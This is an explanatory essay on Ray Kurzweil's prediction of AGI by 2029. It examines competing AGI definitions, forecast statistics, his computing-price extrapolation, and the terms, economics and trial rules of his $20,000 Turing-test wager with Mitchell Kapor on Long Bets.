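# Predicting artificial general intelligence by 2029, and what public bets on AI timelines are worth

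## What does it mean to predict AGI by a given year?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the full range of cognitive work that people can. Ray Kurzweil, an American computer scientist turned futurist, predicts that it will exist by 2029. Darren Orf (2026) of *Popular Mechanics* traces the prediction to 1999. Kurzweil repeated it in April 2026, when he told a conference in San Francisco that AGI would definitely arrive by 2029 at the latest, as Cha Min-ju (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper *Kookmin Ilbo*.

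*Bet 1* (Mitchell Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) is a $20,000 wager on a version of this claim. The statement at issue is "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." Kapor, a software entrepreneur, backs the statement and Kurzweil opposes it; the money goes to the winner's chosen charity. The wager does not use the term AGI, but Kurzweil makes the connection in his 2005 book. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (AI Impacts) quotes a sentence from the book in which he expects computers to pass the test by the end of the 2020s and takes a pass to indicate intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans.

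### The Turing test

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (*Mind*, 1950). He wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", because settling the meaning of "think" by ordinary usage would amount to taking an opinion poll. He started from a parlour game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. They type their answers so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then has a machine take the man's part, and asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before. The machine therefore has to do about as well as a person at the same deception. In the version most people now have in mind, judges converse by text with a machine and with one or more people, the human foils, and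 try to tell which is which.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, points out that Turing's 1950 paper specifies neither the length of the questioning nor the sophistication of the judges and foils. A five-minute chat with a credulous judge is a much easier test than two hours with a hostile expert. Forecasters treat the differences as large. On Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, Matthew Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked whether an AI would pass the version in the Kapor–Kurzweil wager before 2030. In October 2025 the crowd gave this an 85% chance. For another question on the site, about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the crowd's estimated chance of an AI passing by a given date did not reach 75% until October 2033.

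Kurzweil argues that the test measures general intelligence because a competent judge can ask about anything people know or do. In his statement for the wager, he says that no set of tricks would let a machine pass a properly designed test without fully human-level intelligence. Others dispute that, and many forecasters now define AGI in other ways.

### Three definitions of AGI

Kurzweil restated his definition of AGI in June 2024. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims that AGI is near, had understood from an interview that Kurzweil was moving his date to perhaps 2032. In an email correcting this, which Marcus (2024) published, Kurzweil defined AGI as "AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can" and said he still expected it by 2029. He explained that his interview remark was about matching the best human poets, which is a higher bar and might take longer.

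That definition is ambiguous. If "an educated human" means one ordinary graduate, the machine needs only that person's competence, which for a history graduate does not include writing a proof in topology. If it means whichever educated person is trained for the task, the machine needs the competence of all of them together, which no human has. The remark about poets suggests that Kurzweil does not mean the best people in each field, but it does not settle whether he means the ordinary practitioner or the ordinary graduate. He also does not name anyone to judge whether a system qualifies. Marcus, who predicts that AGI will not exist by 2029, uses his own criteria, so the two men could each believe in January 2030 that they were right.

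Metaculus deals with the vagueness by means of a checklist. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has been open to forecasts since August 2020, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, gives the conditions in full. One system has to meet all of these:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can exchange images and audio as well as text, and in which the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask it.
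- With suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.
- On a large question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, it averages at least 90% and scores no lower than 75% on any task.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark by the name of APPS, with one answer allowed per problem.

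The system must also be "unified", so that a developer cannot qualify by combining four specialised programs. It should, for instance, be able to explain its reasoning on a question or report its progress on the model car. Either a public demonstration or a credible statement from the developers can settle the question. If there is neither, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. In August 2025 the crowd's median date was July 2032. A March 2026 copy of the page, stored by Longterm Wiki, gives September 2032.

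The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records), sets a much higher bar. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It is compared with how people performed in 2025, so the bar doesn't rise if professionals get better at their jobs. Because the definition covers every such occupation, falling short in just one is enough to delay the date. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert on the panel gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

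A footnote to the Institute's article on that survey describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This requires more skill than the main text does but is looser about the range of tasks AGI must cover. If panelists saw both wordings, they may not all have used the same definition. They were also forecasting a vote, because the Institute asked for the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

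Suppose that in 2029 a company sells a system that handles any desk task about as well as a competent graduate but costs ten times a graduate's wage, and that nobody has connected it to a robot. Kurzweil's prediction would have come true on an ordinary reading of his email. The Metaculus question would stay open because it requires the system to assemble a model car. The system would also fail the Institute's definition because it costs too much and probably isn't skilled enough.

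It is hard to say how much of the gap between 2029, 2032 and 2050 comes from wording, because the dates come from different people: one man, about 1,800 volunteers, and a panel recruited for a survey. The fairest available comparison is within Metaculus, where forecasters thought a pass in the wager's test very likely before 2030 but put the even-chance date for the full checklist in 2032. The two groups of forecasters were not identical (525 people had answered the question about the wager), but a gap of that size on one site is a good reason to check which definition of AGI any dated prediction uses.

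### In 2029, by 2029, a median of 2029, a mode of 2029

The year needs as much care as the definition. Take an invented forecaster who has settled on one meaning of AGI and spreads her belief about its arrival like this:

| Year AGI arrives | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 10% | 14% |
| 2029 | 16% | 30% |
| 2030 | 12% | 42% |
| 2031 | 9% | 51% |
| 2032 to 2040 | 24% | 75% |
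| After 2040, or never | 25% | 100% |

She gives AGI a 14% chance of arriving before 2029 and a 16% chance of arriving during that year. Her chance of AGI "by 2029" is therefore 30% if "by" includes the year itself, as it does in the wager, where Kurzweil has until the end of 2029. It is 14% if "by 2029" means before the year begins.

Her *modal year*, the single year she thinks most likely, is 2029, assuming she spreads the 24% for 2032 to 2040 fairly evenly. Her *median year*, by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2031, when the running total passes one half. She can therefore honestly tell a journalist that 2029 is the most likely year for AGI while believing that AGI will probably not exist by the end of 2029. She would have to move another 20 percentage points into the first three rows to make 2029 her median, and nearly all of her probability there to agree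 with Kurzweil's "definitely".

Kurzweil's 2029 is a *point forecast*, a single date with no probability attached. "Definitely" shows that he is confident, but it could mean 90% or 99.9%.

In forecasts of this kind, the most likely year (the mode) tends to come before the median, because there is a limit to how early AGI can arrive but hardly any limit to how late. The Metaculus crowd estimate of August 2025 is skewed in this way, with a 25% chance of AGI by late November 2027, 50% by July 2032 and 75% by December 2041. The second quarter of the probability therefore covers less than five years, while the third covers more than nine.

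Confusing the mode with the median has caused trouble in practice. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of runaway AI development in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median that roughly matched the story when the team began writing, but it had moved later by the time they published. When the team released newer forecasts, several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, compared the old mode with a new median. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project explains the difference between the terms, calls the comparison wrong, and concedes that it had not reported its old medians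 or its new mode very prominently. A reporter who noted the invented forecaster's mode one year and her median the next would announce a two-year delay even though the forecaster had not changed her mind.

A median can also be conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is the experts' median year if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts' conditional chance of AGI by the end of 2065 is 75%, or about 60% overall, so their unconditional median falls between 2050 and 2065. This arithmetic is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts. The Metaculus date needs almost no such correction, because the question's scale runs to 2199 and the crowd put only a 1.4% chance on anything later. Comparing Metaculus's 2032 directly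 with 2050 therefore understates the gap between the two groups.

### Odds and the break-even probability

A bet puts a number where a point forecast has none. Suppose someone risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b*, and believes that the chance of winning is *p*. On average the bettor gains *b* with probability *p* and loses *a* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected gain is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*a*.

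This is zero when *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), the *break-even probability*. A bettor expects to profit only if they think their chance of winning is higher than that.

Suppose someone risks $100 to win $300 if AGI exists by the end of 2029. At these three-to-one odds, the break-even probability is 100/400, or 25%. The invented forecaster puts the probability at 30%, so she should accept the bet, with an expected gain of 0.3 × $300 − 0.7 × $100 = $20. If each side staked $100, the break-even probability would be 50% and she would expect to lose $40, so she should decline, even though 2029 is the year she considers most likely for AGI to arrive.

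Her opponent risks $300 to win $100, and breaks even if the chance of *no* AGI by then is 75%. A sceptic who puts that chance at 90% expects to gain 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $300, or $60. Both bettors expect to gain because the break-even probability lies between their beliefs, as it normally does when two people bet only for the money.

A forecaster who accepts a bet therefore shows only a minimum for her confidence. If she risks $100 to win $300, she shows that she thinks the chance is above 25%, but she could believe it is 26% or 99%. To show that she is close to certain, she would have to accept worse odds. Risking $1,900 to win $100 makes sense only if she is at least 95% sure. The same formula applies to prices in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Someone who buys a contract for 30 cents that pays a dollar risks 30 cents to win 70, and breaks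 even if the chance is 30%.

The formula treats a dollar in 2029 as worth the same as a dollar on the day of the bet, and it leaves out whatever a bettor gains in satisfaction or reputation. Neither omission matters much in a bet that lasts a month, but both matter in the Kapor–Kurzweil wager, because it runs for 27 years and neither man keeps the money.

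## Where did the year 2029 come from?

Kurzweil's first book, which he wrote in the 1980s, ended by predicting that machines would match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050, as he recalled in *The Singularity* in 2001. He narrowed this to 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and argued for that date at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). To arrive at that year, he estimated how many calculations the human brain performs each second and extrapolated the price of computing to find when $1,000 would buy that many. He then allowed some years for researchers to work out the brain's "software" by studying it.

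### The law of accelerating returns

The extrapolation depends on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) explains that people use the products of one stage of technology to build the next. Engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous chips, so each improvement makes the next one easier and the gains compound. Buyers also spend more on computing as it becomes better value, which speeds up growth further.

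Kurzweil argues that any particular way of building computers will reach a limit, but that engineers then switch to another, so growth continues overall. He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 calculating machines, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890s through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law, which describes how many transistors fit on a chip, covers only the last of these five technologies. According to Kurzweil, the speed available for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of his essay.

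In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he turns this into equations. Let *V* be computing power per unit of cost and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

*V* = *c*₁*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*.

Substituting one into the other gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computing grow exponentially as well, as *N* = *c*₃exp(*c*₄*t*), and assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to *N* × *V*. The solution is

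*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄) exp(*c*₄*t*)].

This is a double exponential, in which the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

The equations show what follows from Kurzweil's assumptions but don't test them. In the same appendix, he considers other growth equations, including d*W*/d*t* = *W*², which would make knowledge infinite at a finite date. He rejects that result because matter and energy seem to be finite, and prefers the double exponential because it matches his data. So the "law" is a curve fitted to past prices, with a plausible explanation of why it might continue. The physicist Paul Davies objected that exponential growth never lasts. Kurzweil answers that a new technology has taken over at least four times already, which is evidence for his view, but a small sample.

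Kurzweil also uses the law to convert other people's forecasts. In the 2001 essay, he recalls a Nobel laureate on a panel who said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that this was reasonable at the current rate of progress, but that the rate doubles every decade, so a century's worth of progress would take 25 years. (A steady doubling every decade gives 30 years, but he assumes that the doubling speeds up too.) He also says that when he gave his date for AI at a Stanford meeting, experts there estimated about a hundred years. Without a record of that meeting, the story is only his recollection, and the essay's anecdote about nanotechnology doesn't corroborate it. Converting forecasts this way also requires measuring progress in general, which is much harder than measuring the price of a calculation.

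### When $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computation

Kurzweil's estimate for the brain is a multiplication. He takes 100 billion neurons, gives each an average of 1,000 connections, and assumes that each connection performs 200 calculations a second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

He described this as conservatively high. In 2005 he halved it to about 10¹⁶, which he thought was enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Reproducing the important behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹, a thousand times more. He preferred the lower figure partly because engineers had already built working models of some regions. His favourite example was Lloyd Watts's simulation of part of the auditory system. He noted that efficient simulations of this kind needed about a thousandth of the computation that the neurons could theoretically perform.

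For the price of computing, he fitted this formula to his twentieth-century data:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

It gives about 2.5 billion for the year 2000. It reaches 10¹⁶ at the end of 2022 and 2 × 10¹⁶ late in 2023, so halving the brain estimate moved the date less than a year earlier. Kurzweil accordingly gives the date as "around the year 2023" in both the essay and the appendix, but in the main text of both books, and elsewhere in the same essay, he puts it at around 2020.

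No equation accounts for the remaining six to nine years before 2029. Kurzweil's 1999 book has a chapter of predictions for each of the years 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In the 2019 chapter, people often report that computers have passed the Turing test, but not under rigorous conditions. By 2029 machines pass routinely, though people still argue about whether they are the equals of humans. The year therefore looks like a milestone set thirty years after publication, and the prediction allows for a first rigorous pass some years earlier. In 2005 Kurzweil expected effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a pass by the end of the decade. The German trade paper Computerwoche listed his dates as 2020 for the hardware, 2025 for a simulation of the whole brain and 2030 for a machine with the range and subtlety of human intelligence, which suggests that he meant them as approximate.

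Kurzweil was sometimes less precise about the date even after he had published it. In his 2001 piece on the singularity, a year before he bet on 2029, he predicted machines comparable to humans "within 30 years" and wrote that he had basically not changed his view of the range from 2020 to 2050.

### How much the date moves

At the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Edward Rothstein, a fellow speaker, suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more complex than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil answered that it would hardly matter, because exponential growth makes up for large errors quickly. If the price of computing halves every *T* years and the brain turns out to need *k* times as much computation, the hardware arrives late by

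*T* × log₂ *k* years.

The table compares the delays at two steady rates with those Kurzweil gave at the symposium. His are shorter because he expected the doubling time to keep falling.

| Brain needs | Delay if computing per dollar doubles yearly | Delay if it doubles every 18 months | Kurzweil's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times more | 3.3 years | 5 years | not given |
| 1,000 times more | 10 years | 15 years | 9 years |
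| 1 million times more | 20 years | 30 years | 17 years |
| 1 billion times more | 30 years | 45 years | 26 years |

This is a good answer to someone who thinks human-level machines are centuries away, but it gives little support for a particular year. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁹ calculations a second, the higher of Kurzweil's 2005 estimates, his formula puts the $1,000 machine in 2031. That leaves no time before 2029 for the software work he had allowed for.

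The date is even more sensitive to the growth rate, which he didn't vary in his reply to Rothstein. Getting from his formula's figure for 2000 to 2 × 10¹⁶ takes about 23 doublings. With one doubling a year, the hardware arrives in 2023. With one every 18 months it arrives in 2034, and with one every two years it arrives in 2046. Adding six months to the doubling time therefore delays the hardware more than a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would at the original rate.

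Kurzweil's own earlier forecast shows the effect. His magazine column *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1992) used the same brain estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶, but assumed that the speed and capacity of a neural computer would each double every 18 months, so that its power would quadruple. On that basis, a personal machine would match the brain's speed in 2012 and its memory in 2019. By 2001 he had moved the date for speed eleven years later, while keeping the same brain estimate.

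In *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, Kurzweil says that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. If that covers the years to 2023, where his chart ends, computing power per dollar doubled about every 16 months. The formula implied growth of about 220,000 times over the same period, about twenty times as much. If the formula was right about 2005, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in 2023 and, at the slower rate, will buy 10¹⁶ in about 2029. This calculation is rough, since the 2024 chart shows the best machines available and the formula was fitted to a wider set. Still, Kurzweil's growth figure suggests that the hardware is several years behind the schedule he published, although he concludes in the book that "we have kept on schedule".

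The date when $1,000 buys as much computing as a human brain matters less than it might seem, because the budget is arbitrary. Kurzweil chose $1,000 to represent a personal computer, and in 2001 he expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010. A laboratory that can spend $1 million gets the same computation ten doublings sooner. The price trend shows when a given amount of computing becomes cheap, but the first human-level machine could be very expensive.

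### Hardware does not supply the software

The main objection to this is that a computer as fast as a brain is not necessarily as intelligent as one. Kurzweil agrees, calling the hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and he made the same point in the 1992 column. He disagrees with his critics about how soon the software would follow.

Kurzweil's plan was to copy the brain's design. Researchers would scan brains, build mathematical models of each region, and run improved versions of those models on much faster hardware. In 2001 he thought the most practical way to capture every important detail would be to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries, with the technology ready by around 2030. That was late for a machine due in 2029, and in the 2005 book he expected these scans during the 2020s. He also described copying an entire scanned brain into a computer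 without understanding how it works as a whole, but Kurzweil (2000) gave 2035 as an example year for that. The 2029 prediction therefore relied on researchers understanding the brain, or at least its main operating principles.

Kurzweil had two reasons for expecting this understanding to come quickly. The first, which AI Impacts takes from his 2005 book, was that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, databases of brain information were doubling about as often, and working models followed soon after the data. The second was that the brain's design has limited complexity, because the human genome contains it. He put the genome at about a billion bytes, or roughly a hundred million without the redundancy, which was about the size of Microsoft Word at the time. Most of the brain's detail comes from repeating that design and from learning.

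The genome argument does put a limit on how much there is to discover, but a short program can be very hard to work out from its behaviour, and genes specify a brain only through years of growth in a body. The argument from growing data is weaker. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil confused collecting data about the brain with understanding it, and that understanding was growing only linearly. Exponential growth in data would produce linear growth in understanding if each doubling of the data added the same amount of insight.

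Kurzweil's argument also has a gap, as AI Impacts points out, because he never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress. He could calculate a date for computing because he had a unit, a starting point, a growth rate and a target. His case for software included a growth rate for brain scans, but no measure of how much researchers understood or how much they needed to understand. Without a known target, even exponential growth could take five years or fifty to get there.

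### The route that AI took

Researchers built today's language models, including the GPT-4 and Gemini systems that Kurzweil discusses in his 2024 book, by training large neural networks to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text. This training adjusted billions of numbers inside each network to reduce its errors. Further training made the systems better at following instructions and solving problems. The networks are loosely based on ideas about neurons, but nobody had to map a brain to make them.

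Kurzweil had considered this possibility. In the 2001 essay he wrote that people would train massively parallel neural nets to understand language, that computers would be able to read on their own by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read "all of the world's literature". But he gave this idea only one paragraph, and went on to call reverse engineering the brain "the most compelling scenario" for mastering the software of intelligence. He also based the target for his hardware calculation on the brain.

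If a trained network meets Kurzweil's definition of AGI in 2029, that would not by itself vindicate his argument. Someone might predict that a parcel will arrive on Thursday because the train takes two days. If the train never leaves and the parcel comes by air on Thursday, the prediction is still correct, and anyone who bet on Thursday should collect. But it would be a mistake to rely on the same person's railway timetable next week.

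Kurzweil could reply that his law was never about a particular technology. He expects engineers to abandon one method for another, and cheap computing will help whichever method they choose. I think this reply is partly right.

Trained networks use vast amounts of computation, so their success supports his view that cheaper computing would drive progress in AI. However, that view doesn't imply 2029 in particular. He got the year by comparing computers with the brain and adding time to reverse engineer it, and neither the comparison nor the reverse engineering played much part in how AI developed. Training depends on the total computation a company can afford over weeks or months, which is different from the calculations per second that $1,000 buys.

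If the 2029 date proves correct, it would therefore be a success for Kurzweil as a forecaster and for his emphasis on computing, though getting the exact year right would involve some luck. It would lend little support to his forecasts that depend on scanning brains from the inside or connecting them to computers.

### What Kurzweil has said since

Kurzweil has kept to the year ever since. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that in a February 2008 talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, he gave 2029 as the year AI would both pass the Turing test and reach human-level intelligence. On the jacket of the 2024 book, the publisher says AI will "exceed human levels of intelligence" by the end of the decade. In his email to Marcus that June, Kurzweil insisted that he had not revised or redefined the prediction.

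Kurzweil has kept the year 2029 but changed the event he predicts for it. In 1999 and 2005 he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, and in the 2024 email he predicted AGI. He sees no change because he treats the two as equivalent, but anyone who doubts that will count them as separate predictions.

His wording of April 2026, "definitely" and "at the latest", is the firmest, although he conceded in the same talk that the definition of AGI may be vague, as Lee Bo-hee (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun*. "At the latest" makes 2029 an outer limit, although the argument behind it never had a margin of error that small. Computing has become cheaper more slowly than his formula implied, and the software came from an unexpected direction. Those changes push the date in different directions, and it would be a coincidence if they cancelled out exactly. Kurzweil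 is confident enough to be writing a book for publication in 2029, with a title that translates from the Korean report as *AGI Has Arrived!*

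## What exactly did Kapor and Kurzweil bet, and how will it be settled?

Kurzweil wins the wager if a computer passes a specified version of the Turing test before the end of 2029, and Kapor wins if none does. Neither man has to prove whether the machine thinks or is conscious. Kapor chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he co-founded, to receive the money if he wins, and Kurzweil chose the Kurzweil Foundation. Kurzweil has described the $20,000 stake as coming from both of them, which makes it $10,000 each.

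### How Long Bets works

Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly founded Long Bets in 2002. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, runs it. Business Insider reports that two grants from Jeff Bezos made the launch possible. Kelly explains in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that the founders wanted people to answer publicly for their predictions and put their reasoning on record.

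Anyone can pay $50 to publish a prediction on Long Bets under their real name, with an argument for it. The prediction becomes a bet when a challenger offers a counter-argument and the two agree on a stake of at least $200 each. Both pay up front, and the foundation treats the payments as tax-deductible donations. It invests the money, keeps half of the growth to run the site, and lets the other half build up for the winner's charity. Kelly says the winnings go to charity to avoid laws against wagering.

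Taking the money at the start protects the winner from an opponent who can't or won't pay 27 years later. The bettors still have to trust the foundation, which cannot legally guarantee that the winner's charity will receive anything. For most of his bets, the blogger Jeff Kaufman confirms the terms by email and relies on the other person's honesty. In *Long Term Bets* (jefftk), he recommends Long Bets mainly for people who have very little trust in each other.

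Every bet on the site is at even odds, so the break-even probability is 50%, ignoring the wait for settlement. A bettor who is nearly certain can't show it by offering an opponent three-to-one odds, but can offer to raise the stake. Kapor did this informally in 2008, when he told Kelly that he would double, triple or quadruple the bet with Kurzweil or anyone else.

### What the 27-year wait costs

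A stake that sits in the fund until 2029 can't earn more elsewhere or pay for charitable work in the meantime. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, worked out how confident a bettor must be for a bet to raise more money than investing the stake and donating the proceeds later. Gwern guessed that the fund grows by 3% a year for the charity, and assumed 7% for a stock-market index. Each dollar staked brings the winner's charity two dollars plus growth, because the opponent's dollar goes with it. If *p* is the chance of winning and *t* the length of the bet in years, the bet is worthwhile only when

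2*p* × 1.03^*t* > 1.07^*t*.

For a two-year bet, *p* must be above 54%. The threshold reaches 100% at a little over 18 years, so on any longer bet even someone sure to win would do better to invest the money. The Kapor–Kurzweil bet runs nearly nine years longer than that. On these figures, $10,000 in an index fund grows to about $62,100 over 27 years, while the two men's $20,000 grows to only $44,400.

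In *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (jefftk, 2019), Kaufman makes the more favorable assumption that the fund also earns 7%, so the only cost is the half of the growth that the foundation keeps. By his method, the winner's charity would receive about $72,100, and a bettor would need to be 86% sure of winning.

| Length of bet | Confidence needed if the fund earns 3% | Confidence needed if it earns 7% and the foundation keeps half |
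|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% | 53% |
| 10 years | 73% | 66% |
| 16 years | 92% | 75% |
| 27 years | impossible | 86% |

In October 2025, forecasters on Barnett's question gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. Someone who was that confident in 2002 and bet on his side would have roughly broken even under Kaufman's assumptions and lost heavily under Gwern's.

Both calculations assume that a bettor sees no value in a donation to his opponent's charity. If Kurzweil thinks the Electronic Frontier Foundation does some good, losing is less bad for him, so he can sensibly bet even if he is less confident of winning. The calculations also leave out publicity and the value of a public record, which Kapor and Kurzweil presumably wanted more than an efficient way to give $10,000.

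Gwern argues that Long Bets has not delivered much accountability either, since it had registered only 29 bets in nearly 15 years. The fixed odds are part of the reason. Someone who thinks an event is 40% likely can bet against someone who thinks it is 60% likely, but someone who thinks it is 50% likely gains nothing by betting against someone who is certain. Gwern also reports that Warren Buffett, who made the largest bet on the site, had his money invested in a Treasury bond and then in shares of his own company instead of the fund. Gwern concludes that the foundation should consider closing the service. That seems a fair judgement of Long Bets as a way to raise money, but the Kapor–Kurzweil wager has been more useful than most because it supplied a detailed test that forecasters on another site were still making predictions about two decades later.

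### Kapor's argument and Kurzweil's reply

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) emphasises how much a judge can ask about, including art, science, relationships, personal history and unusual analogies between them. He grants that a computer might get a perfect score on the SAT or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because those depend on recalling facts, but he doubts that one could match the imagination people show across everything they do.

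Kapor's main reason is that people understand the world by living in it. They have bodies, interact constantly with their surroundings, feel emotions that affect what they can think, and reflect on themselves. A computer has none of these experiences, so a clever judge who asks about them should be able to expose it. Kapor does not think reading could make up for this, because people have never put most of what they learn from experience into words, and perhaps couldn't. A machine educated from a scanned library would know a great deal but still have gaps that a judge could find.

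Kapor also questions Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain. Nobody had shown that running the brain's algorithms would be enough to reproduce human mental life, and scientists knew little about how the brain interacts with the hormones that regulate emotion. Earlier scientists had compared the brain to a telephone switchboard and the heart to a pump, and he expected the comparison between brains and computers to break down in the same way. (The heart does pump blood, so one of his examples works against him.)

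In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) agrees that bodies matter but says machines will have them too, real or virtual. He also agrees that responding well to emotion is the most complex thing people do, but he thinks researchers can study and copy this ability because it is something the brain does. He thinks the hormone system adds little complexity. The test measures only performance, so a machine needs a good enough model of itself and other people to talk convincingly, whether or not it is conscious.

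Kapor had also pointed to the "expert systems" of the 1980s, programs that applied specialists' rules and worked poorly outside narrow fields. Kurzweil agreed that they were limited, but he did not regard their failure as evidence against future machines, which he expected to rely on recognising patterns, as he thought the brain did.

Kurzweil calls the point about experience Kapor's "most compelling argument". He answers that machines with bodies will learn by dealing with people and by watching vast amounts of human interaction in virtual reality over the web. Today's language models instead learned mostly from text, the kind of learning Kapor had said would fail.

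Because the judges see only text, tacit knowledge can affect the result only if it changes what a candidate types. Suppose a judge asks what goes wrong when you carry a full tray of glasses down a spiral staircase in socks. A human foil can answer from experience, while a machine has to work out an answer from what people have written about trays, stairs and socks. If written language contains enough indirect evidence about physical life, the machine can answer as well as the foil, even if nobody has answered that exact question in writing. Kapor's argument shows that the task is hard, but it doesn't show that text lacks the necessary evidence.

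Kurzweil also points out that a human foil can talk about a real childhood, while the machine has to invent one and keep it consistent for two hours, which most people would find hard. He concludes that a machine will need to surpass ordinary human intelligence to pass. He could therefore lose the bet even if AGI arrives by 2029. A machine that can do any office job might meet his definition of AGI but fail the test because its invented childhood is unconvincing.

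### How a trial works

Kurzweil recalls that he and Kapor took months to negotiate the rules. Under those rules, which Kurzweil wrote up in consultation with Kapor, a three-member committee organises the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or designate someone to fill it. Those two members choose a third to represent a middle position, and the Long Now Foundation chooses if they can't agree. If either man is unavailable, the foundation also fills his place, and must try to find someone who shares the views in his 2002 essay.

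The test takes place in sessions of at least three trials. Each trial goes as follows:

1. The committee picks three judges and three human foils. The judges should not know the foils, either personally or by reputation.
2. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each foil for two hours. This takes each judge eight hours, so a trial has 24 hours of interviews.
3. The foils and the computer try to seem as human as possible. All of them may lie about their lives.
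4. Each judge decides whether each of the four candidates is a human or a machine.
5. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

The computer must pass two tests based on these results. At least two of the three judges must call it human, and its median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two foils. The median of three ranks is the middle one, so a computer ranked 1, 2 and 4 has a median of 2.

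The judges, foils and committee members must be biological humans whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines, whether implants or external computers. This rule prevents judges from running the chats through detection software and foils from pasting in a chatbot's answers. Taken literally, it could also disqualify anyone who regularly uses a computer to think, which would leave very few candidates by 2029, so the committee will presumably treat it as a ban on assistance during the test. The computer being tested can use any technology except living neurons, so even a scanned human brain running as software would qualify.

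### The chance that a perfect imitator passes

Suppose each judge independently calls the computer human with probability *p*. The chance that exactly two do so is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the chance that all three do is *p*³. Adding them gives the chance of passing the human-or-machine test:

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If the judges guess at random, *p* is 0.5 and the computer passes half the time. At *p* = 0.7 it passes 78% of the time, and at *p* = 0.9 it passes 97% of the time. Real judges may not be independent, because they could notice the same flaw. If they always agreed, a computer with *p* = 0.7 would pass only 70% of the time.

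The ranking can fail a computer that has fooled most of the judges. In this invented trial, judges A and B both mistake the third foil for the machine:

| | Computer | Foil 1 | Foil 2 | Foil 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Judge B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Judge C | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Median | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Two of the three judges have called the computer human, so it passes that part, but it fails the trial because it has outranked only one foil.

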